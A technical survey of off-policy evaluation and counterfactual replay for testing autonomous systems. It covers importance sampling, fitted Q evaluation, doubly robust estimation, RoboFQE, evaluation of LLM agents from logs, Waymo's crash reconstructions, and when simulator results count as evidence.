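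With 10,000 logs, there is a 99% chance that none matches, in which case the estimated failure probability is zero. If one log matches and ended in a violation, the estimate is $1{,}048{,}576/10{,}000 \approx 105$, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. These estimates would average to the right answer over many repetitions, but no single estimate is useful.

Policies that differ less cause the same trouble in longer runs. The average squared weight is a rough guide to how many logged runs are worth one run of the target policy:

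| Target's chance of picking the first action | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the logging policy) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 20,000 | $3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 1 | 1 million | $10^{30}$ |

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named the problem after the curse of dimensionality.

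A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but introduces some bias when there are few logs. In the example with one matching log, the estimate is that log's outcome. If no logs match, the estimate is undefined.

### Getting more out of each log

#### Per-decision weighting

Often a system's performance is a sum of rewards $r_t$, numbers that score what happened at each step. An action cannot change a reward that came before it, so the tester can weight each reward by only the choices made up to that point:

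$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\rho_{1:t}^{(i)}\,r_t^{(i)}, \qquad \rho_{1:t} = \rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. In the two-action example, one log in 32 now contributes to the estimate for step 5, with a weight of 32. This weighting also assumes that the outcome splits into rewards for separate steps. If everything depends on the last step, as when a coding agent's work either passes its tests or fails them, it does not reduce the variance. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that even with this weighting, the variance easily grows exponentially with the run's length.

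#### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids weights altogether. It estimates a function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the target policy from then on. This function satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The tester starts with a rough guess at $Q$, computes the right-hand side for every recorded step, fits a regression to the results, and repeats. The final estimate is the average of $Q$ over the starting states, with the actions that the target policy would choose there.

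In the two-action example, half of all recorded steps contain the first action, so a typical log supplies ten useful steps instead of none. The method can also join the start of one run to the end of another. For example, a car might slow down early and then speed up again in one log, while a slow car stops in time in another. Together, these logs help evaluate a policy that slows early and then stops, even though no log contains that whole sequence.

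Joining runs is valid only if the state $s$ contains everything that affects the future. If $s$ omits whether the road is wet, the slow car in the second log may have stopped in time because its road was dry, while the road in the first log was wet. The regression must also be able to represent $Q$. Jiang and Li warn that when it can't, the resulting bias is hard to quantify from the data.

#### Doubly robust estimation

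Doubly robust estimation starts from a fitted $\hat Q$ and uses weighted logs to correct its errors, much as control variates correct a simulator. With $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$, the tester works backwards through each log from $D_{T+1} = 0$:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The estimate is the average of $D_1$ over the logs. Suppose that for the braking car, $\hat Q$ predicts violations in 1% of approaches with early braking and 3% with late braking. The model alone gives 2% for the new version. In the logs, late braking led to violations 5% of the time, two points more than predicted. Late braking makes up a fifth of the logs and has a weight of 2.5, so the correction is $0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.02 = 1\%$, which raises the estimate to the correct 3%.

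Jiang and Li proved that the estimate is unbiased, even if $\hat Q$ is poor, as long as the logging probabilities are known and $\hat Q$ comes from separate data. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) write in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the estimate is good if either the model is accurate or the logging policies are known.

The weights still multiply whatever the model cannot predict, so long runs remain a problem in an unpredictable environment. Jiang and Li also showed that in certain settings no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than this estimator. To reduce the variance further in those settings without adding bias, the tester has to assume more about the environment.

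#### Marginal weighting

Liu and colleagues assumed that the state is complete, as fitted Q evaluation does, and used this to weight single steps instead of sequences. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that the system spends in state $s$ under the target policy. The weight of a recorded step is

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

and the average of $w(s,a)\,r$ over all recorded steps estimates the target policy's average reward per step.

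For example, a robot might patrol a ring of rooms under a logging policy that moves it clockwise 90% of the time, while the target policy moves it anticlockwise 90% of the time. The weight for a whole 20-step run can range from $9^{-20}$ to $9^{20}$. But in the long run both policies visit every room equally often, so the ratio of their visit frequencies is 1 for every room, and each step has a weight of 9 or 1/9, however long the patrol.

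Usually the first ratio is unknown. Write $\omega(s)$ for it. Liu and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition, which holds for every next state $s'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\omega(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - \omega(s') \;\Big|\; s'\right] = 0.$$

The weighted arrivals in a state must match that state's weight. An algorithm searches for the $\omega$ that comes closest to satisfying this condition in every state. Any error in the estimated ratio biases the result, so marginal weighting reduces variance but risks bias.

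### Coverage

Weights can only correct for actions that appear in the logs. The coverage condition is that, in every state the target policy reaches,

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_0(a \mid s) > 0.$$

Suppose the new car swerves in 1% of approaches and the old one never did. The old car's logs then contain no evidence of how often swerving hits someone. If the other approaches contribute 0.1 percentage points to the new car's failure probability, the total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%, and logging more drives by the old car would not narrow that range.

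Importance sampling does not reveal this. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) explain in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that it estimates only the part of the target policy's value that comes from actions the logging policy can take. An estimate of failure probability therefore counts every swerve as safe. The average weight provides a partial check, since it should tend towards 1 but here tends towards 0.99. In long runs the weights vary too much for this check to work, and dividing the weights by their sum removes it completely. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the value of swerving by extrapolating from other actions, and may overestimate or underestimate it.

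### Obstacles in the logs of whole systems

Many planners are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in the same situation. If such a planner made the logs, they contain only one action per situation, and coverage fails wherever the new planner would do something else. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), which deals with ranked lists of items shown to users, finds that all existing estimators are then substantially biased. If the new planner is deterministic and outputs a precise steering angle, almost no logged action matches it exactly, so nearly every weight is zero. Fitted Q evaluation can handle this case, since it needs only the action that the new planner would take.

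Logs often don't include the probability of each action being chosen. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFQE* that robot datasets mix data from human operators, scripted controllers and earlier software versions. A tester can estimate the missing probabilities, but Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) note in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* that importance sampling may then be biased. Small errors also compound because the probability ratios from each step are multiplied together. If every ratio is 5% too high, the weight of a 100-step run is about 130 times its correct value.

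Hidden state is harder to detect. A human driver might brake because a child at the kerb looks ready to run, which no sensor records. Braking is then correlated with danger in the logs, and an estimator may treat it as a cause of collisions. Logs from a driverless car are less prone to this error, because engineers can record everything its software used to choose an action. But two situations can still look identical to the car and end differently, for example if a van is hiding a pedestrian in only one of them. This undermines fitted Q evaluation and marginal weighting, which rely on a complete state.

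Finally, the logs of a good system may contain no failures, in which case every importance-weighted estimate of the failure probability is zero, whatever the target policy is.

### Logs of software agents

Agents built on language models have long runs, and their choice of actions is unlimited because each action is a piece of text. Many developers evaluate them more simply, by replaying logs. To estimate the effect of switching to another model halfway through a task, they assume that the rest of the recorded run would have been unchanged or that the second model's recorded results still apply. Both assumptions ignore the feedback loop, as an open-loop test does.

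*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured the error on bug-fixing tasks of up to 50 steps. It rebuilt recorded runs up to a chosen point and then continued each one twice, once with the same model and once with another. When a smaller model took over from a larger one early in the task, only 8% of the recorded steps after the switch still applied, compared with 74% when the larger model continued. When the larger model took over from the smaller one, 3% still applied, compared with 27% when the smaller model continued, so the smaller model often departed from its own recording too. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the problem, because Gonuguntla compared the exact text of commands, and two differently worded commands can do the same thing.

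Replay also mispredicted all five cases in which either the prediction or the actual result was a success. There were only five because these models solved at most 3% of the tasks. Off-policy estimators would in principle account for the switch, but Gonuguntla expects them to perform poorly because they multiply 50 ratios and because one model is very unlikely to write exactly what another would.

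Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, confirmed this on four agent benchmarks, where the weight of a single run could differ from 1 by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Over six comparisons, the average rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings of agents was −0.61 for importance sampling, −0.15 for doubly robust estimation and 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation. Importance sampling with the weights divided by their sum averaged 0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute some of its high scores to rounding errors. Their method, which trains a model to simulate the environment's responses to the new agent, averaged 0.82.

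The test was easier than it sounds. In five of the six comparisons, the agents to rank were five versions of one agent, acting at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time. A tester could probably rank them well without any data by guessing that more random actions make an agent worse. The study also measured only rankings, so it provides no evidence that the estimated success rates were close to the true ones.

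### RoboFQE and robot arms

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues applied fitted Q evaluation to robot arms controlled using camera images. A pretrained vision network turns the images into features for the regression. Most robot logs don't record whether the task succeeded, so a second model infers this from the last image. The method needs neither action probabilities nor a simulator.

The main test used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving objects on a table. For every task, the logs held 50 human demonstrations and 25 runs by partly trained policies. Deng and colleagues compared RoboFQE with three learned video models, which generate imagined footage of the target policy at work. The errors below are relative to the true value:

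| Task set | Longest run (steps) | RoboFQE | Best video model | RoboFQE, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 3.4% | 8.4% | 19.2% |
| Object | 280 | 4.6% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Goal | 300 | 2.3% | 8.0% | 23.1% |
| Long | 520 | 5.6% | 54.4% | 30.9% |

The video models get worse on long tasks because each generated frame builds on the errors of earlier ones. RoboFQE avoids this problem because it generates no frames. Its accuracy also depends on pretraining the vision network, without which the error on the Long tasks rose to 32%.

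These errors are in discounted value, not success rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success after 300 steps counts for about 0.05. On the Long tasks, the target policy succeeded 43% of the time, but its true discounted value was 0.029. Two other tests used no discounting, so they estimated success directly. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with chains of five tasks, the policy completed 4.32 tasks on average. RoboFQE estimated 3.61, and the video models estimated between 1.04 and 1.59. RoboFQE also estimated a 54% chance of completing all five tasks, compared with a true rate of 76%.

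On a real robot arm that stacked blocks, RoboFQE's average error was 7.5%, compared with 10.3% for the best video model, but the uncertainty on both figures is large enough that this ranking could be due to chance. RoboFQE's estimates correlated better with the true success rates, at 0.90 against 0.68 for the next best method, even though the success detector misclassified about one run in six.

#### Where RoboFQE fails

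The last column of the table shows the effect of logs with few failures. Without the runs by partly trained policies, the errors were five to ten times as large, because the regression had data on hardly any states that led to failure and so overestimated $Q$. This is a serious drawback for safety testing, where failures are the main interest but data on them is the scarcest.

Deng and colleagues found a second weakness when they added a policy that moved the arm at random and never succeeded. Its true value was zero, but RoboFQE's estimates on the Object and Goal tasks ranged from about 0.36 to 0.55, well above the average true values of a trained policy (0.15 and 0.26). On the Spatial tasks, including the random policy lowered the correlation between estimated and true values from 0.93 to 0.54. None of the random policy's actions resembled those in the logs, so the regression was extrapolating.

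Deng and colleagues therefore recommend the method for policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour, such as successive versions from one training process. The LIBERO policies fit that description well because they learned from the same demonstrations that made up most of the logs. They say it is still an open question how accuracy depends on coverage when the inputs are images. The method also does not itself indicate when a policy is too far from the logs.

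### Adding a few chosen trial runs

If the logs lack certain actions, the tester can go and collect them. Also in October 2026, Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, worked out which trial runs to add to a fixed set of logs. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time that the target policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $q(s,a)$ the corresponding share in the logs and trial runs combined. Their measure of mismatch is

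$$\Psi(q) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}.$$

It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero anywhere the target policy goes. They proved that, under certain conditions, the mean squared error of marginal weighting is at most a constant times $\Psi/n$, where $n$ is the total number of runs.

In an example with only two situations, the target policy spends half its time in each, but 99% of the logged data comes from the first and 1% from the second, so $\Psi = 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01 \approx 25$. If trial runs make up a tenth of the data, $\Psi$ falls to 4.5 when the target policy drives them and to 2.6 when they contain only the second situation. The best trial policy is therefore usually different from the target policy.

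A real car can't start in any situation the tester likes, because it has to drive there. The optimisation therefore chooses among visiting patterns $x$ that the environment allows:

$$\min_{x}\;\Psi\big((1-\alpha)\,d_0 + \alpha x\big) \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a').$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of visits in the logs, $\alpha$ is the share of trial runs, $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities between states. The constraint requires visits to a state to equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best solution, and the trial policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. Since $P$ and $d$ are unknown at first, Li and colleagues estimate them from the logs, run a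 third of the trials, update the estimates and repeat.

#### Results on Waymo's driving data

The logs came from human driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and the target policy was a driving program trained by reinforcement learning. Its value was a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. The table gives the typical error of each estimate, multiplied by 100:

| Logged drives | Trial runs | Logs only | Trials driven by the target policy | Chosen trials |
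|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Going from 500 to 2,000 logged drives hardly changed the error of the log-only estimate, although with good coverage, four times the data would have roughly halved it. Fifty chosen trials cut the error by about 70%. Li and colleagues left per-decision weighting and doubly robust estimation out of the table because they were so unstable.

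Choosing trials helps most when there are few of them. With 200 trials, or with fewer logs, letting the target policy drive worked about as well. Li and colleagues did not report the simplest alternative, which is to let the target policy drive and average its results without using the logs. With 200 trials, that might be accurate enough.

The trial runs also took place in Waymax, a simulator built on the recordings, so the study doesn't show how the method would work on a road. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps a second, 88% of the weight falls on the first two seconds of each drive, so the estimate barely reflects dangers that take longer to develop. The error bound for continuous states doesn't strictly apply to this experiment, because the study used the same logs to group similar states and to estimate the value.

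### Designing the logging policy in advance

A developer who expects to evaluate new versions later can make the current version's logs more useful. Douglas and colleagues derived the best logging policy for a system that makes one decision per run. If $m(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to the event of interest, the logging policy should choose each action with probability proportional to

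$$\pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}.$$

In one example, the target policy picks the first of two actions 10% of the time. The event follows the first action 90% of the time and the second action 10% of the time. The best logging policy picks the first action 25% of the time, which gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy. If the target policy is deterministic, running it is the best way to collect the logs.

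Douglas and colleagues had recommendation systems in mind, where the event is a user choosing to play something. They point out that the best logging policy produces at least as many of these events as the target policy, which is good for business. But if the event is a collision, the best logging policy causes at least as many collisions as the target policy would, so the formula is better suited to simulators and test tracks than to public roads.

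Companies that run several versions at once may already have the variety of logged actions they need. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, require only that the versions together cover the target policy's actions. Suppose one version always brakes early and supplies 600 logs, and another always brakes late and supplies 400. Neither set of logs is enough on its own to evaluate a policy that does each half the time. Pooled, they are equivalent to logs from a single policy that brakes early with probability 0.6, and the weights stay close to 1, at 0.83 and 1.25. Pooling works if both versions met the same mix of situations. Like the formula for the best logging policy, it applies to single decisions, because over a long run a policy that switches between early and late braking produces sequences that neither version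 recorded.

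## Counterfactual replay of recorded runs

To judge whether earlier braking would have prevented a particular collision, engineers have to keep the circumstances of that run the same and change only what the car did.

### Infer, change, rerun

A structural causal model gives "the circumstances" an exact meaning. It writes each step of a run as a fixed function,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ stands for everything that affects the outcome but that the system does not control, such as the grip of the road. All the chance in the model sits in these hidden conditions, so once they and the actions are fixed, only one run is possible. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, answer a counterfactual question by inferring the hidden conditions from the record, replacing the action, and running the model forward under the same conditions.

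Suppose the car was travelling at 10 metres per second, braked 15 metres from the pedestrian and hit them at 5 metres per second. From $v^2 = v_0^2 - 2bd$, its deceleration was $b = (100-25)/30 = 2.5$ m/s², so the road was wet. On that road the car needs 20 metres to stop. Braking 22 metres away would have prevented the collision, but braking 18 metres away would only have reduced the impact speed to about 3 metres per second. A forecast that ignored the record would overestimate the car's chance of stopping within 18 metres, putting it at 80% if four roads in five are dry.

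### Two models that agree on every experiment

The braking example works because the one hidden condition that matters can be determined from the record. Often that isn't possible, and more data may not help. Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations at a crossing. Late braking leads to a collision in five of them and early braking in four, but the logs record only whether there was a collision.

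| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision whether the car brakes early or late | 4 | 0 |
| Collision only with late braking | 1 | 5 |
| Collision only with early braking | 0 | 4 |
| Collision rate, late braking | 5% | 5% |
| Collision rate, early braking | 4% | 4% |

Model B could describe a street where a car that brakes late hits pedestrians and a car that brakes early surprises the driver behind. If the car braked late and collided in one run, early braking would have prevented the collision with probability 1/5 under model A and with certainty under model B. No trial can distinguish the models, because each real approach happens only once, with one kind of braking. Recording more detail, such as which collisions came from behind, could help.

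One way to choose a model is to assume monotonicity, which here means that early braking never causes a collision that late braking would have avoided. This assumption selects model A, but it cannot be tested with these logs, and it gives the wrong answer on a street like the one in model B.

### The Gumbel-max assumption

Monotonicity applies to two outcomes, but a run can usually end in many ways. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, extended the idea with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ happened, the changed action can lead to outcome $j$ instead only if it raises the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. In their example, outcome 2 happened:

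| Outcome | Probability, actual action | Probability, other action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

Without the stability condition, one model that fits these probabilities implies that outcome 3 would have followed, and another implies outcome 4. Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the other action makes it less likely. The condition rules out outcome 3 and leaves outcomes 2 and 4.

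The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition and also supplies probabilities. It generates an outcome by adding random noise $g_j$ to the logarithm of each probability and taking the largest sum:

$$Y = \arg\max_j\,(\log p_j + g_j), \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j),$$

with each $u_j$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To replay a run, the computer draws noise values that would have produced the observed outcome, keeps them, substitutes the new probabilities and again takes the largest sum. In the example, outcome 2 would have happened anyway with probability 0.77, and outcome 4 would have replaced it with probability 0.23.

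The assumption therefore lets a tester draw counterfactual runs from any probabilistic model with a finite set of states. But Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot distinguish this mechanism from others with the same probabilities, so it remains an assumption. With two outcomes, the assumption reduces to monotonicity, so a tester who relied on it would always choose model A.

They demonstrated it on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. A treatment policy learned from the records looked better than the original under weighted importance sampling, although it was actually worse. The average over counterfactual runs was just as misleading. The individual runs were more useful, because they helped identify records for an expert to check. In about 10% of the records, the patient died but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. For one such patient, the full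 chart showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while blood glucose, which the model had left out, was dangerously low.

### From single runs to an average

Counterfactual answers for single runs also add up to an estimate of average performance. If $\tau$ is a logged run and $\tau_\pi(u)$ is the run that the target policy $\pi$ would have produced under hidden conditions $u$, then

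$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p(u\mid\tau)}\big[R(\tau_\pi(u))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward and $\pi_0$ the logging policy. The equation holds if the model is correct, because the policy has no influence on the hidden conditions. It needs no importance weights, and it can evaluate a swerve that never appears in the logs, though only as well as the model predicts swerves.

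Replay takes its scenarios from reality instead of inventing them as an ordinary simulation does. Buesing and colleagues compared the two on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with 90% of the tiles blanked out at random at each step. A model that generated its own puzzles often produced unsolvable ones, so its estimates were poor. Inferring each puzzle from a full 50-step log gave accurate estimates, while importance sampling was off by more than 80%. The test favoured replay because the program was given the exact rules of the game and learned to infer puzzles from examples that included the answers. Buesing and colleagues warn that poor inference could attribute an outcome to the agent when the environment caused it, which would make other actions look better than they are.

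### Replaying takeovers and new software

Whenever a safety driver takes over from the software, carmakers ask whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects during that driving, and 29 more that Waymo found by simulating what would have happened without the takeover, so more than half of the contacts in the safety record come from simulation.

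Testing a new software version on old logs raises the same problem. The recording is valid until the new version first acts differently, and after that a model has to simulate the other road users. Suppose the new version brakes at 5 m/s² from 15 m/s, where the old one kept going. Another car is following 10 metres behind at the same speed and can brake equally hard.

| Following driver | Result |
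|---|---|
| Continues as recorded | hits the car at a relative speed of 10 m/s |
| Brakes after 1 second | hits the car at a relative speed of 5 m/s |
| Brakes after half a second | stops 2.5 metres short |

An error of half a second in the traffic model can change whether the replay shows the new version causing a crash. Simply making the traffic reactive can also remove the event under study. *DRARL* (2025), which trains driving software on reconstructed takeovers, points out that rule-based simulated drivers may not repeat the behavior that made the human take over. Its simulated traffic reacts, but within constraints set by the recorded reason for the takeover.

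#### Fitting and checking reactive traffic

Engineers fit a rule-based driver model by choosing the settings, such as preferred following distance, that best reproduce recorded trajectories. Learned models predict each road user's next movement from the recent past. Both kinds of model depend on logs in which most drivers behaved normally, so the logs contain few reactions to a sudden stop.

The easy check is to give the model the car's recorded path and compare the simulated traffic with the real traffic. *ReactDrive* (2026), a system that generates video of a drive with reacting traffic, does better on this check than its competitors. There is no recording to compare with when the path is altered. *ReactDrive* applies five manoeuvres to each of 100 scenes and counts apparent collisions, among other measures. Fewer collisions may mean that the simulated drivers are more realistic, or that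 they are too alert, which would hide the new version's mistakes.

*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) selects more demanding tests. The car must depart clearly from its recorded path in a physically possible way. The departure must cause a conflict if the other drivers carry on as recorded, but one that reasonable drivers could resolve. These tests can expose traffic that fails to react, but they can't establish how a particular driver in the log, who may have been distracted, would have reacted.

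#### Losing the event that prompted the question

Many simulators built from logs skip the inference step. They generate a plausible continuation from the history $H$ before the change and a new action $a'$, without using the recorded continuation $F$. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that this samples from $p(Y \mid H, a')$, whereas the counterfactual is $p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F)$. If a car came out of a side street just after $H$ ended, the generated video may leave it out.

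To measure this, Zhang and colleagues ran 186 cases in the CARLA simulator three times each: as recorded, with the new action, and with the new action but without the event. They scored generated videos from 0, if they matched the run without the event, to 1, if they matched the true counterfactual. Two video models scored 0.38 and 0.31, so their videos were closer to the run without the event. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 when the researchers used the recorded frames to redraw the scene from the car's new position and let the models fill in only the gaps.

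These tests covered the first second after the change, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that drivers need about a second to react. A longer replay has to preserve the recorded event and also let people respond to the car.

*SimScale* (2025), which rebuilds scenes from real drives to train planners, found that reactive traffic raised planners' benchmark scores by about one point, even with fewer simulated scenes. This modestly supports using reactive traffic in training, but it does not show that replaying a single run leads to the right verdict.

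### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

The logs of a good system contain few serious crashes, so Waymo studied crashes that did not involve its own vehicles. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts with all 107 fatal crashes that occurred between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, a suburb where Waymo operates. It excludes those with missing records, unsuitable roads or no ordinary passenger vehicle to replace, which leaves 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing the study's purpose or Waymo's involvement.

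Waymo then ran simulations in which its software replaced one human driver at a time. The software took the role of either the initiator, the road user who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, or the responder, who had to react. Waymo simulated some crashes twice, once with its software in each role.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Unchanged |
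|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect result for initiators is unsurprising because the software avoided these crashes by staying in its lane, obeying signals and waiting for a gap, as it is designed to do. The simulated sensors also performed at their typical level, so the study did not test how often the car might misread a signal. The responder results are more informative. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the car needed no hard braking or sharp steering. In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

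#### What Waymo held fixed

In a strict replay, the conflict would often not have occurred. If the original driver was speeding, a car that obeyed the limit would have reached the junction later and missed the other vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the starting position so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. This makes the test harder, but it then measures how the software would handle a similar conflict rather than the original one.

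The other party never reacted, even if the real one had. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) makes the same simplification. Scanlon and colleagues call it conservative, since people usually brake before a crash. That is probably right in most cases, though a frightened driver can also swerve into the car's escape path. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so a parked van could not hide anyone, and a car that braked hard could not be hit from behind.

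Each crash had only one reconstruction, apart from variations in the timing of some traffic lights. Scanlon and colleagues ran every simulation five times and reported the worst result, which accounts for randomness in the software but not for errors in the police records. They acknowledge that some crashes were avoided by small margins, so slightly different speeds could have changed the result.

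### Comparison with an attentive driver

Many of the original drivers were impaired, which makes them an easy standard to beat. The follow-up study compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober human watching the conflict, using the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo car had needed an urgent manoeuvre. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) report that the software prevented 12 of the crashes and the human model prevented 10. The software cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the human model cut it by 84%. A difference of two crashes is small, but the software also had the lower injury risk in every case.

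The human model starts with the Waymo car's speed and position before the conflict, so the comparison isolates the emergency response but gives the car no credit or blame for how it approached. This mattered in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who ran out from between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman objected that a careful driver would already have slowed down amid the school traffic.

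A rough calculation shows that a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child with the same braking over the same distance, because braking from 17 to 6 mph removes about as much energy as braking from 16 mph to a stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. The agency had not determined the cause when it published these preliminary facts in March. Waymo's claim about reactions and Koopman's claim about speed can both be true because they concern changes to different actions.

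Waymo has since adopted a newer human model, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo. Peer review and the blinded reconstructions protect somewhat against bias, but the company still supplies the software, the simulator and much of the standard of comparison. In a stronger test, an outside group would choose the crashes and the human model, and set the scoring rules before seeing any results.

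### Crashes that the old records do not contain

Even a perfect replay of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that the system would cause. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes, and the system avoids 90 of them but causes 30 others. The replay would show a 90% reduction in crashes, but the true reduction is 60%.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash of this kind. A routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their method does not cover crashes the system initiates, and listed other methods Waymo uses to look for them, including replays of its own logs. Takeovers are also valuable because they record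 the system's own mistakes.

Crash counts from public roads include both old and new kinds of crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. It found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. They ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, but other vehicles ran into them from behind only 40% less often. This fits the Chandler simulations, where being hit from behind was the only kind of crash that the software could do nothing about. The study does not confirm the Chandler results for fatal crashes, because those are only a small share of police-reportable crashes.

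## When simulated tests count as evidence about the real system

The failure estimate for OpenPilot, the near-collisions of ACAS X and the Chandler reconstructions all come from simulators. Whether these results apply to real cars and aircraft depends on each simulator's credibility, meaning how far a tester can rely on its results for a stated purpose. The same simulator's credibility can vary widely from one purpose to another.

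Suppose three versions of the car at the crossing fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of real approaches, but in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of simulated ones. The simulated and real rates have a correlation of 1, and a developer using the simulator would correctly choose the best version. But a regulator who took the simulated rates literally would underestimate each version's failure rate by a factor of ten.

A simulator can also mislead when its average failure rate is correct. Suppose the real car fails in 1% of approaches, 0.9% because it brakes late on wet roads and 0.1% because low sun blinds the camera. A simulator that renders sunlight badly might show late braking in 1% of approaches and no failures from glare. After engineers fix the braking, the simulated failure rate falls to zero, but the real car still fails in 0.1% of approaches.

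Each use therefore needs its own test:

| Use of the simulator | Test of its credibility |
|---|---|
| Choosing between versions | Run several versions in simulation and in reality, including some of similar quality, and compare the order |
| Estimating a failure rate | Compare the simulated and real rates on matching scenarios |
| Predicting the effect of a change, such as rain | Make the same change in both and compare how much the failure rate moves |
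| Finding rare failures | Recreate known real failures in the simulator, and repeat simulated failures on a test track |

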